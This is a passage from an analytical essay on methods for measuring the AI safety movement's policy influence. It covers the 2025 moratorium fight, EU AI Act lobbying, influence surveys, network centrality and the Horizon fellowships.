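- On May 16, 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the clause. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media and AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation were also campaigning against it that month.
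- On May 22 the House passed the bill with the clause in it.
- On June 3, 260 state legislators wrote to Congress in opposition. The same day Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican in the House, said that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause.
- On June 27, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it.
- On June 29 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses.
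- On June 30, after child-safety advocates and populists around Steve Bannon had attacked the compromise, Blackburn abandoned it. The Senate removed the clause early the next morning.

The 99 to 1 margin is misleading because senators had no reason to be seen defending the clause once it was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The amendment needed 51 votes, and the Democrats and their allies had 47. Researchers therefore need to explain why at least four Republicans were ready to join them, and whether they would have been ready without the safety groups.

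The safety groups pass the obvious hoop test because they were active weeks before Blackburn's reversal, but so were the attorneys general, the state legislators and the child-safety groups. In explaining the reversal, Blackburn said the compromise could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" and did not mention catastrophic risk. Tennessee had also passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, so Blackburn had a reason to resist the moratorium that was unrelated to the AI safety movement. The governors and attorneys general had their own reason, since the moratorium would have taken power away from their states.

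Safety groups could still have mattered as organisers. Encode worked with bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and Nashville singers, and Revanur doubts that all the opponents of federal override would have found one another without active coordination. This account is compatible with Blackburn's. If a safety group had introduced the singers to Blackburn's staff, it would have influenced her through a concern about music. Dated emails or meeting records could confirm such an introduction. Without them, the claim rests on the word of Revanur, who is well informed but has an interest in it.

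The clause would therefore probably have been defeated without the safety groups. The governors, the attorneys general, the child-safety groups and the populists would all still have opposed it, and only four Republican votes were at stake. This judgement is less certain for the days around the compromise, when a little more support for Blackburn's deal might have saved a weaker moratorium.

The clause might also have failed without the governors, or without the child-safety groups. If so, the same reasoning implies that none of these opponents had any influence, although together they defeated the clause. Researchers can avoid this result by asking about the opponents' combined influence, which was clearly large, since nobody else was trying to stop the clause. But this doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the safety groups.

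### Two accounts of a retreat in Brussels

A process-tracing study and a campaign group's investigation cover the same events in the making of the European Union's AI Act, so the two can be compared. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of foundation models, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. By December the Parliament had settled for much less. Most models would face only transparency rules, and further duties would apply above a computing threshold that only GPT-4 was thought to have reached.

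In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) finds it puzzling that the Parliament made its text stricter even though American companies lobbied hard before the June vote. In March 2023 alone, members of the Parliament disclosed 67 meetings with outside interests about the act, and in May OpenAI's chief executive threatened to leave Europe. In Wang's account, the difference after the vote was the arrival of two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. In November their home governments joined Italy in opposing any binding rules on foundation models.

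Wang tests three explanations for the start-ups' success. The first is that they used different tactics or arguments from the American companies. Wang rejects this because both groups lobbied privately and through the media, and both warned about European competitiveness. The second is that officials found the start-ups more credible. Wang finds some indirect support for this but no way to observe what officials believed. Wang favours the third explanation, that the start-ups had access to their own governments that the American companies lacked. Aleph Alpha, for example, had 12 meetings with German ministers and senior officials between June and November 2023.

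Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, agrees that the start-ups "tipped the scales", but presents them as partners of the large American companies rather than rivals who succeeded where the Americans had failed. It cites Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, and suggestions that Mistral had done the "dirty work" for bigger companies. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were already negotiating while Mistral lobbied against the rules. The claim that Mistral acted for Microsoft requires this overlap, but the overlap doesn't confirm it, because Mistral was developing foundation models itself and would have opposed strict rules on them anyway.

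The campaign group also gives evidence against Wang's favoured explanation. It reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met European heads of state in 2023, so the start-ups were not the only companies with access. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments, probably because those governments disclose fewer of their meetings than the Parliament does.

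Timing is a problem for both accounts. The start-ups began lobbying in June 2023, just as the bill moved from the Parliament to negotiations in which national governments had a say. Governments that wanted a domestic AI industry might have resisted the Parliament's text even if neither start-up had asked them to. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended that the ministry become more visible on AI, so the ministers may have sought out the start-ups rather than the reverse.

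The final text is not clear evidence of the start-ups' influence either. France, Germany and Italy had proposed to rely on codes of conduct, but the law kept binding duties for the largest models. It defines those models by computing power, roughly as Microsoft had recommended in October.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, had also attributed the three governments' position to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which may lend that explanation some support. But Wang took the figure of 12 meetings and other key facts from Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner organisations, so on those points the thesis and the investigation should count as one source in the Bayesian calculation.

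The witnesses in the case also have reasons to exaggerate. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, boasted after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on that" the next. A start-up founder benefits from appearing to influence the president. Aleph Alpha's internal lobbying papers are better evidence, because the company did not write them to impress the public. In them, the company argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves, a position the German government then adopted. This match is still weaker than smoking-gun evidence, because American companies had been making the same argument since 2022.

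Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) describes a later episode with more distinctive evidence, the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the next draft made that change. The shared wording is strong evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the Commission had already promised that the code would create no extra burden.

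### Cases chosen because they were won

Researchers who trace a movement's influence tend to study its victories, which makes ordinary lobbying look powerful. They find meetings with the bill's author, letters of support and help with drafting, but the same things happen when bills fail. Encode worked with Wiener on both SB 1047 and SB 53, for example, and only SB 53 became law. A researcher who studies only victories has no basis for estimating how often the same evidence would turn up if the advocates had made no difference, and Bayesian process tracing requires that estimate.

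One remedy is to list every bill the movement supported, including those that died in committee, choose some at random, and look for the same links in each. This is slow work, and a movement only a few years old has few bills to choose from. But tracing defeats is also useful because a group's influence may appear only in a later law.

In the case of SB 1047, for example, official documents confirm each step from the movement's sponsorship of the bill, through the veto and the expert report, to SB 53. This chain is better documented than anything available for the negotiations of August and September 2025. Its weak point is the step from the bill to the report, because Newsom might have asked for expert advice anyway. He noted in his veto message that state agencies had been analysing AI risks since an executive order of September 2023, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. But he announced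 the expert group together with the veto, as an answer to the problem the bill had raised, and it is hard to see why he would have done so at that moment without a bill to veto.

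## Can surveys tell us who has influence?

The people who negotiated SB 53 know far more about who shaped it than the published documents show. Researchers measure attributed influence by asking participants like these who shaped a decision. A survey is much quicker than tracing a decision step by step, and it can cover hundreds of groups. But it measures what people believe, or are willing to say, about influence.

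### Self-ratings, peer ratings and expert ratings

In a self-rating, a group judges its own influence. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, asked Swiss organisations how much influence they had on the country's energy policy, on a scale from 1 ("No influence at all") to 6 ("Very strong influence"). Groups know their own work better than anyone else, but two groups with the same influence may give themselves different scores.

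Peer ratings reduce this problem by using many judges for each group. Oeri and colleagues also asked every organisation to list the ones it considered influential, and counted how many others named each organisation. A researcher can divide this count by the number of respondents, so that a group named by 12 of 40 respondents scores 0.3.

Expert ratings come from people who observe or run the policy process, such as academics and officials. For *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, Albareda, Braun and Fraussen (2023) interviewed the European Commission officials in charge of 28 legislative proposals. Each official named the key interest groups and then answered the question "to what extent were stakeholders mentioned decisive for the final policy outcome?" with "not at all" (scored 1), "to some extent" (2) or "to a large extent" (3).

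Albareda and colleagues checked these answers by asking interest group representatives the same question. Officials and representatives gave identical scores in 31 of 43 cases (72%), which the researchers take as confirmation that the measure is valid. I am less convinced, because nearly all the answers were a 2 or a 3. Given how often each side chose each score, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The survey also covered only groups that an official had named, so it can't show whether officials overlook some influential groups.

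Dür also warns that a few prominent cases may shape experts' view of a group, and that experts may repeat common beliefs such as "big companies are powerful". Any respondent asked about influence in general has to average over many decisions, which hides the differences between those decisions.

### Checking a group's claim against other accounts

In 1999, Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren proposed a method called EAR (ego, alter, researcher) that combines ratings with process tracing. The researcher collects the group's own account of its influence (ego), compares it with the accounts of other key players (alter), then checks both against independent evidence (researcher).

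For example, the ego account could be the claim by Encode founder Sneha Revanur that safety advocates helped keep the rules on internal use of models in SB 53. For the alter accounts, a researcher would ask Senator Wiener's staff, the governor's office and the trade groups that wanted a weaker bill. The researcher would then read the drafts from August and September 2025. If nobody had proposed removing the rules, the claim would be doubtful, even if many people believed it. The claim would be much stronger if a trade group had asked to remove the rules and Wiener's staff had refused, using an argument from Encode.

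Comparing accounts is most useful when the people giving them have opposite reasons to mislead. A group that wants credit and a rival that wants to deny it are unlikely to give the same account unless it is true. In EU trade policy, however, Dür and De Bièvre found that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained that they were weak and the other side was powerful. When this happens, every group's account of its own influence conflicts with its rivals' account, and only the researcher's own evidence can show which is right.

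### Three measures of the same Swiss organisations

Researchers usually measure influence in only one or two ways, so when their studies disagree, it is hard to know whether the cause is the measure or the setting. Oeri and colleagues used three measures on the same organisations: self-ratings, peer ratings and preference attainment. They invited 680 organisations that had responded to official consultations on energy policy to take a survey, and 312 gave usable answers in 2019. To score preference attainment, they took 44 questions from two of the consultations and recorded whether parliament's final text matched what each organisation had asked for.

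They also asked how much each organisation spent on politics per year, with seven possible answers from less than 5,000 Swiss francs to more than 1 million. The table shows the typical score on each measure and how it changed when the political budget rose by one step on this scale.

| Measure | Typical score | Coefficient for one step up in budget | What the coefficient means |
|---|---|---|---|
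| Self-rated influence | Average 2.78 out of 6 | 0.23 | 0.23 points higher |
| Mentions by peers | Average 3.2, median 0, maximum 118 | 0.45 | 57% more mentions, among organisations likely to get any |
| Preference attainment | 61% of positions matched the outcome | −0.05 | Odds of a match 5% lower |

Most positions matched the outcome, yet no respondent named more than half of the organisations as influential. Self-ratings had a modest positive correlation with peer ratings, but peer ratings were not correlated with preference attainment.

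Between the lowest and highest political budgets, self-rated influence rose by about 1.4 points, but the chance that parliament's decision matched an organisation's position fell from about 68% to 61% for organisations that did not represent business. The fall is less certain than the rise because, although statistically significant, it disappeared when the researchers replaced political budget with the number of staff who followed politics. The safer conclusion is that organisations with more to spend on politics rated themselves as more influential but did not get more of what they asked for.

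Oeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that organisations with larger budgets ran more public campaigns, which made them less successful. In their statistical model, these campaigns account for about half of the negative relationship between budget and success. But they acknowledge that other research associates public campaigning with poorer groups, and organisations may also campaign in public because they are already losing.

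The other explanation is that rich organisations had shaped the bills before the consultations began, so parliament could only take away what they had won. This doesn't quite fit the measure, which compared each position with the final text, so an early win that survived in parliament would still count as a match. The explanation works better for issues they had won so early that the consultations didn't cover them.

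Some of the disagreement may also arise because the survey covered influence on energy policy as a whole, while the attainment score covered 44 questions about two laws. Swiss voters rejected one of those laws in a 2021 referendum, two years after the survey, so an organisation could score well on a law that never took effect.

Even so, the results make most sense if the measures capture different things. Preference attainment partly reflects luck, while perceived influence partly reflects reputation, which a large budget may help to create. Self-ratings and peer ratings agree, which Oeri and colleagues find reassuring, but both could be wrong in the same way if everybody assumes that organisations with money have influence. The researchers also point out that organisations may receive money because people already believe they are influential.

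In their data, membership of official working groups that draft legislation accounted for 22% of the link between budget and self-rated influence, but only about 5% of the link between budget and ratings by other organisations, and that 5% could easily be zero. Contributions to newspapers, radio and television accounted for 13% of the link with other organisations' ratings. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both an organisation's activities and its influence, which is unlikely to be entirely true. But they fit the common suspicion that people remember a visible campaign better than quiet work on a text.

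### Do lobbyists know when they have won?

The Swiss result seems to conflict with American evidence. *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (McKay 2013) summarised a study of nearly 800 lobbyists and 77 issues. The study measured success in three ways: each lobbyist's own assessment, the average assessment of everyone on the same side, and whether the proposal became law. An organisation's income predicted none of them. But the study measured success, not influence, and it used an organisation's whole income instead of its political budget, which may be a very small share of a large company's income. When Oeri and colleagues used total budgets, the link with self-rated influence was no longer significant in Switzerland either.

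McKay also found that business lobbyists reported more success than public interest lobbyists, although they were no more likely to get the outcome they wanted. In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler examined this gap using the same interviews. Each lobbyist had said whether their client or organisation had "achieved all, most, about half, few, or none of its objectives" on a proposal. Lobbyists answered "most" or "all" 69% of the time when their side got its preferred outcome and 32% of the time when it did not.

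Some of that 32% may have been right. Lyons and colleagues recorded only whether a proposal had become law. A lobbyist who fought a bill and persuaded the legislature to cut its penalties by nine tenths before passing it would count as having lost, but could fairly claim to have achieved most objectives. Such partial wins are a weaker explanation for which lobbyists gave high ratings. Those who earned more, lived in the Washington area or had worked in Congress reported more success than others with the same outcome, although these traits did not make the outcome more favourable. Well-paid lobbyists may be better at winning concessions that the outcome measure would miss, but I think overconfidence more likely explains most of the gap. The lobbyists had little to gain from boasting, because the researchers had promised them anonymity.

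Public interest lobbyists, by contrast, understated their success. After accounting for the outcome, they were 11 percentage points less likely than others to report achieving most or all of their objectives. If AI safety groups resemble them, a survey based on self-ratings will make the movement look weaker than the companies it opposes, even where the two have done equally well.

Lyons and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings of everyone on a side. These averages correlated with the actual outcome at .63, compared with .37 for individual ratings. Averaging removes much of the individual bias, but it gives every group on a side the same score, so it can't show whether a safety group contributed more than a labour union that supported the same bill.

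Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, combined the two kinds of rating in a survey of 183 lobbyists on 41 EU issues. They counted a group as influential only if it said so itself and at least one other group agreed. The effect of resources depended on salience, meaning here the amount of media attention an issue received:

| | Group with 1 staff member | Group with 50 staff members |
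|---|---|---|
| Little media attention | 3% chance of being influential | 70% |
| A lot of media attention | 25% | 7% |

They argue that when an issue gets little news coverage, officials depend on expert information, which takes a lot of resources to produce. Once an issue is in the news, officials care more about political support, which a small group can sometimes demonstrate with few resources. In a dispute over a tax on financial transactions, for example, a debt campaign network with five staff in Brussels was influential, while a savings banks' association with more than 30 was not.

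If the same holds for AI laws, the movement should do better in public fights, such as the 2025 moratorium, than in private talks, such as those that removed the audits from SB 53. Both outcomes fit this prediction, but two cases picked in hindsight are weak evidence. The survey result may partly reflect fame, because lobbyists have heard of more small groups when an issue is in the news. Stevens and De Bruycker controlled for each group's access to the media, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

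### Who gains from a powerful AI safety movement?

Nearly everyone who might rate the AI safety movement's influence has some reason to shade the answer:

| Respondent | Reasons to overstate the movement's influence | Reasons to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | To show funders that their grants have worked | To avoid provoking opponents, and to let legislators take the credit |
| Industry opponents | To present a law as the work of a well-funded outside network, and to raise money against it | To show clients that their own lobbying works |
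| Legislators and officials | To blame someone else for an unpopular clause | To present a bill as their own work or as what voters want |
| Journalists and academics | They remember visible campaigns | They rarely see the drafting |

Safety groups' motives to overstate and to understate their influence need not cancel out. Because the movement depends on a few large funders, a group can claim credit in a private grant report and stay modest in public. A researcher would then find its influence overstated in the grant reports, and might find it understated in answers to a questionnaire.

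Press coverage shows several of these motives. In 2026 the Washington Examiner wrote that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project "have had a hand in driving" a divide between the Trump administration and three Republican-controlled states. Its headline emphasised the groups' "links to the Left", so the story was stronger the more powerful they seemed. In Nebraska, the two groups hired lobbyists from the same firm in early January, a Republican legislator introduced a safety bill on January 15, and the groups had spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March.

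As with Encode's donation in Utah, the timing is poor evidence of influence, because the bill was probably in preparation before the groups hired anyone. The Secure AI Project gave a much more modest account, attributing legislators' interest to public support for AI rules. This could well be true, but a group would also want legislators in conservative states to hear it.

The movement's supporters have made large claims too. Brad Carson, for example, claimed that Public First's committees had changed OpenAI's behaviour. Critics such as Wang, in the Stanford student newspaper, have also portrayed the movement as powerful, but their agreement with Carson adds little evidence. Comparing accounts, as the EAR method does, helps when their biases oppose each other, and here both supporters and critics benefit if the movement looks strong. An admission against interest would be stronger evidence,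 such as a safety group naming a clause it failed to change, or a trade association conceding that an opponent's argument had persuaded a governor.

Reputation can also come before any effect on policy. According to the Washington Examiner, Politico called Revanur the "Greta Thunberg of AI" in 2023, before any of the American frontier AI laws existed. A peer survey that year might have ranked Encode highly because respondents recognised the name.

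But a reputation for influence can become real influence. Albareda and colleagues quote the political scientist Michael Heaney, who argues that officials who believe an actor is influential may expect the proposals it supports to advance. Opponents who exaggerate the movement's power could therefore add to it. A survey of legislators would be a good way to measure this effect, because it depends on what legislators believe.

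### A survey about named clauses

Surveys about AI often measure opinions of the technology. For example, the survey that Alexander cited collected AI researchers' views on the risk of extinction, and the one that Batzdorfer and Santagiustina used collected organisations' concerns. A survey of influence needs respondents who took part in specific decisions.

The researcher could start a list of people to survey from public records, such as committee analyses, position letters, witness lists and lobbying registers, which provide names from every side. The usual alternative is to ask each respondent to recommend others, but in a closely connected movement that would keep leading back to the same people. The list should include staff for legislators of both parties, the governor's office and state agencies, as well as companies, trade associations, and labour and child-safety groups. The survey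 should also cover failed bills, because people tend to credit whoever was on the winning side.

The researcher should score each type of respondent separately. Suppose that 24 of 30 people from safety groups name Encode as influential, along with 3 of 10 from industry and 4 of 20 officials. Pooling them gives Encode a score of 52%, but only because half the respondents came from the movement. Among officials the score is 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

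Stevens and De Bruycker's rule, which requires one other group to confirm a claim, would be too weak here because a safety group could easily get that confirmation from an organisation with the same funder or from a former colleague. A stricter rule would require confirmation from an official or an opponent, and would ignore mentions between organisations that share a major funder or have recently exchanged staff.

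The questions should be about clauses. For the audit requirement in SB 53, they might be:

1. Who asked for the audits to be added, and who asked for them to be removed?
2. How do you know? (I was present; I saw a document; someone told me; I am inferring it.)
3. If the Secure AI Project had not existed, would the clause have been stronger, weaker, the same or absent?
4. Which of these organisations affected the clause? (The list includes one that took no part.)

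The second question separates respondents who saw the influence themselves from those repeating a rumour. The last question gives a baseline for name recognition. If 15% of respondents credit an organisation that did nothing, a score of 20% for another group is very weak evidence that it had influence.

The third question asks directly for *x₀*, the policy without the group. The people who negotiated a clause are better placed to guess this than researchers are, and they can answer on the same scale as the clause scores. The signed SB 53 got 1 point out of 3 for incident reporting. Suppose that, of 20 officials, 5 think the clause would have scored 0 without the sponsors, 12 think it would still have scored 1, and 3 think it would have scored 2 because the sponsors' campaign provoked opposition. The average guess for *x₀* is 0.9, so the sponsors' attributed influence on the clause is 0.1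 points. The spread of the answers is at least as informative as the average, since it shows that the officials disagree even about whether the sponsors raised or lowered the score.

The researcher would have to ask soon after the decision, or while the bill was still moving, because memories fade quickly, as Wiener's did after the SB 53 amendments. Getting people to answer may be harder. Oeri and colleagues obtained usable responses from 46% of the organisations they invited, and Albareda and colleagues obtained usable data on 28 of the 64 proposals whose officials they approached. Those rates are respectable for a large survey, but perhaps only a few dozen people took part in the final talks on SB 53. If the governor's staff declined to answer, extra responses from advocates would not make up for it.

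## What do networks of people and jobs reveal?

The few dozen people who negotiate a law may refuse to answer a survey, but much of their working life is on the public record. A researcher can find out where they used to work, who paid their salaries, which letters they signed and sometimes whom they met. Political scientists use these records to map policy networks, the people and organisations active on a policy and the ties between them. Many claims about the AI safety movement's power in Washington are based on such maps.

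### From a list of jobs to a map

The researcher first decides what counts as a tie between people or organisations. Staff biographies list past employers, fellowship programmes publish their placements, and foundations publish their grants. Lobbying registers show which groups hire the same firm, open letters show who was willing to agree in public, and some officials release calendars of their meetings. It is safer to map each kind of tie separately than to draw them all as identical lines, because a grant has a direction and an amount, while signing an open letter may take a few seconds.

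In this invented network, each tie links a person to a place where they worked. Ana and Ben worked at a think tank called Maple and then became fellows in the same Senate office. Cara went from Maple to a House committee. Dev went to the same committee from another think tank, Birch.

Three measures describe how central each person or organisation is. Degree centrality is the number of ties. Betweenness centrality measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others:

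betweenness of *v* = sum, over all pairs of others, of (shortest routes through *v*) / (all shortest routes)

Cara's betweenness is 12. The Senate office, Ana, Ben and Maple are on one side of Cara, and the committee, Dev and Birch are on the other, so Cara lies on every route between 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Ana lies only on routes from the Senate office to Maple and the four nodes beyond it. An equally short route runs through Ben in each case, so Ana's betweenness is half of 5, or 2.5.

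Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for ties to well-connected neighbours. Each score is proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores:

*xᵢ* = (1/*λ*) × (sum of *xⱼ* over all neighbours *j* of *i*)

where *λ* is a constant for the whole network, chosen so that every score can be positive.

| | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector (Maple = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 3 | 12.5 | 1.00 |
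| Cara | 2 | 12 | 0.63 |
| House committee | 2 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Dev | 2 | 6 | 0.23 |
| Ana, Ben (each) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| Senate office | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Birch | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

All four fellows have the same degree. Cara's betweenness is almost five times Ana's, because Ben has the same connections as Ana and nobody else has Cara's. But Ana has the higher eigenvector score, so anyone who calls a fellow "central" needs to name the measure. None of these three measures is a good measure of authority. The Senate office can introduce a bill, yet it has almost no betweenness. The scores also don't show whether former colleagues are still in contact, so Cara's would be the same if Cara had left Maple after a quarrel and never spoken to anyone there again.

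### Ties that mean little

Many published maps show only people, and connect any two who have an organisation in common. An organisation with *n* past and present staff creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so a think tank with 200 creates 19,900, and an open letter with 1,000 signatories creates 499,500. Most of those pairs have probably never met. In the invented network, Ana and Cara would be tied through Maple even if Cara had left five years before Ana arrived.

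Gage reports an example from the 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network, while OpenAI employees were among the backers of Dream NYC, a committee allied with Public First. A map that links people by employer would connect these donors, even though their money went to opposite sides.

A researcher can reduce the problem by counting a tie only when two people worked in the same team at the same time. Researchers can also divide the weight of each tie by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of people in the group, so that a shared job in an office of five counts for far more than a shared signature among a thousand.

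Even careful network maps can suggest more contact than there is. Heinz's *Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared* reviews two studies of lawyers for American conservative causes. The first linked 54 lawyers through the organisations they served and found six well-known figures at the centre, including the former attorney general Edwin Meese. In the second, researchers asked prominent conservative lawyers how often they were in touch with each other. Among 26 of them, a quarter of the possible pairs had contact two or three times a year, and only 3% two or three times a month.

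The way a researcher recruits people can also create a network. A study of American leaders in the 1970s added people whom its first interviewees had named as contacts and dropped 65 leaders who had no connections. These choices guaranteed that everyone left was connected through some chain, yet only 0.7% of the possible ties existed. Similarly, a map of AI safety that starts with one funder and adds its grantees will have that funder at its center.

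### The empty centre

*The Hollow Core*, the best-known study of Washington's lobbying networks, found no one at their centre. The American Bar Foundation study, by John Heinz, Edward Laumann and two colleagues, draws on interviews with more than 300 interest groups, 800 lobbyists and 300 officials in agriculture, energy, health and labour policy. In 1983 and 1984 the researchers showed 776 lobbyists and other representatives a list of 72 prominent ones and asked which they knew well enough to count on for a little free help. The typical respondent named three.

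The researchers then mapped the prominent lobbyists, placing those known by the same people close together. Any fixers who linked the different interests would have appeared in the centre, but it was empty. Even Clark Clifford, a celebrated Washington lawyer, was off to one side. In energy policy, 65% to 79% of the possible ties within each cluster of prominent lobbyists existed, compared with at most 29% of those between any two clusters. In labour policy, union representatives reported only 5% of the possible ties with management representatives.

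The map of Washington left out government officials, who may have filled the empty centre. A later study of criminal justice in Chicago included officials and still found an empty centre.

Size partly explains why the conservative lawyers had a core and the lobbyists did not, but Heinz doubts that it is a sufficient explanation, because the map of energy policy alone also lacked a core. Agreement seems to matter too, since the conservative lawyers were broadly on one side. The AI safety movement resembles them more than it resembles a whole field of policy, so we should expect a map of the movement to have a core, with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) near the middle. That map could not show whether the movement is central in Washington unless it also included the companies, the unions, the child-safety groups and the officials.

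Where brokers exist, they do seem to benefit from the role. In a 1994 study of US health policy, the sociologists Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould found that organisations linking others who had no direct tie had stronger reputations for influence. Government agencies that linked outside groups gained this advantage only if they stayed neutral, which limited how they could use their influence. The study measured reputation, so it has all the weaknesses of attributed influence. It is also hard to know whether organisations became influential by brokering or whether others sought them out because they were already influential.

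### What a connection is worth to a lobbyist

The clearest evidence that personal ties have value comes from the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the organisations that try to influence it. Former congressional staff earn well as lobbyists, but that might be because they understand legislation rather than because they know legislators. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated these explanations by studying former aides working as lobbyists when the senator they had served left office. The aides kept their knowledge of policy but lost their connection to a sitting senator.

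Their revenue fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been more senior. In a 2010 column, *“Revolving door” lobbyists*, the three economists estimated that a typical lobbyist's practice lost $177,000 a year for at least three years. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found similar losses for people who had worked for House members, but only if the member was very senior or sat on an important committee.

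The staff's revenue dropped suddenly when the senator left. A senator in decline may employ weaker staff whose revenue would have fallen anyway, but then it should have drifted downwards before the senator left. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a working-paper version in which the drop also appeared for a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, which is hard to explain by anything except the lost connection.

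*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) studied about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. It treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. This measure is rough and misses many of the strongest ties. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 39% had donated to that relative.

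A connection to a politician still predicted which issues a lobbyist worked on. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists were more likely to take up defence. On average, a lobbyist already worked on or took up 16% of a politician's new issues, and a connection raised this overlap by between 17% and 77%, depending on the statistical model. But lobbyists did not follow politicians of the other party.

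The three economists also found that a lobbying report cost clients 8% to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the issue, and 3% to 5% more if it included a specialist. On an average report of $63,200, that is roughly $5,000 to $6,300 for a connection and $1,900 to $3,200 for expertise. Expertise did seem to help lobbyists reach politicians of the other party. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists.

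Both studies measure what clients will pay for, which is at most access rather than influence. A company might pay $177,000 a year for a lobbyist whose calls a senator always returns, even if the senator never follows the lobbyist's advice. The studies also cover people who leave government to sell their contacts, whereas AI safety funders have mostly paid for people to enter government. The low price of expertise may not apply to AI either. Clients paid little extra for specialists partly because specialists were easy to find, but few congressional offices have had anyone who understands how AI models work.

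### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays technical experts to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. US law allows this, and other programmes do the same. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another of Dustin Moskovitz's foundations, gave $11.8 million in 2023.

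The programme has grown since. In a January 2026 job notice, *Program Director (Talent)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that more than 100 experts had come through the fellowship and that it had supported more than 1,000 people in some way, such as with advice or events. Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's recruiting text.

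TechCongress, an older programme than Horizon, has placed 130 fellows in Congress, and 35 of them (27%) became full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). This rate differs from Horizon's mostly because Horizon's figure includes jobs at think tanks and agencies. Neither programme knows how many of its fellows would have gone into policy anyway, and people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably want to work in policy.

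Horizon became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article described more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks as part of a wider network that Open Philanthropy had funded. The network included Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had received $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million that spring. Critics quoted in the article feared that the network would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal links.

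For the fellowships to have changed a law on the funder's behalf, a chain of four links has to hold. The article contains evidence on each:

| Link | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The programme chose people who shared the funder's concerns | A 2022 Open Philanthropy document mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks | The document also valued "ideological diversity", and Horizon denied screening for beliefs |
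| Fellows went where AI law was being written | The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity | Horizon denied directing fellows to particular offices |
| The fellows worked on AI bills | Two attended a closed Senate forum on AI | Senator Todd Young's fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |
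| A bill came out differently as a result | None | Senator Martin Heinrich's office replied that the senator decides policy |

The first three links are plausible for some fellows. Only the fourth would amount to influence, and the article offers no evidence for it. A denial from a senator's office is also weak evidence, since no senator wants to admit that a fellow on an outside salary wrote a bill. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and his office would not discuss whether the fellow was helping with the plan.

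The claims became stronger as other outlets repeated them. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, added no evidence to Politico's but wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". "Covertly" overstates the secrecy, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, though the former congressman David Skaggs did argue that paying fellows through Horizon masked where the money came from.

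An email in the same article is better evidence than any of the ties. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. A researcher could compare that text with the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley later announced. Even a close match would not prove that the proposal influenced the framework, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also been urging Congress to adopt licensing.

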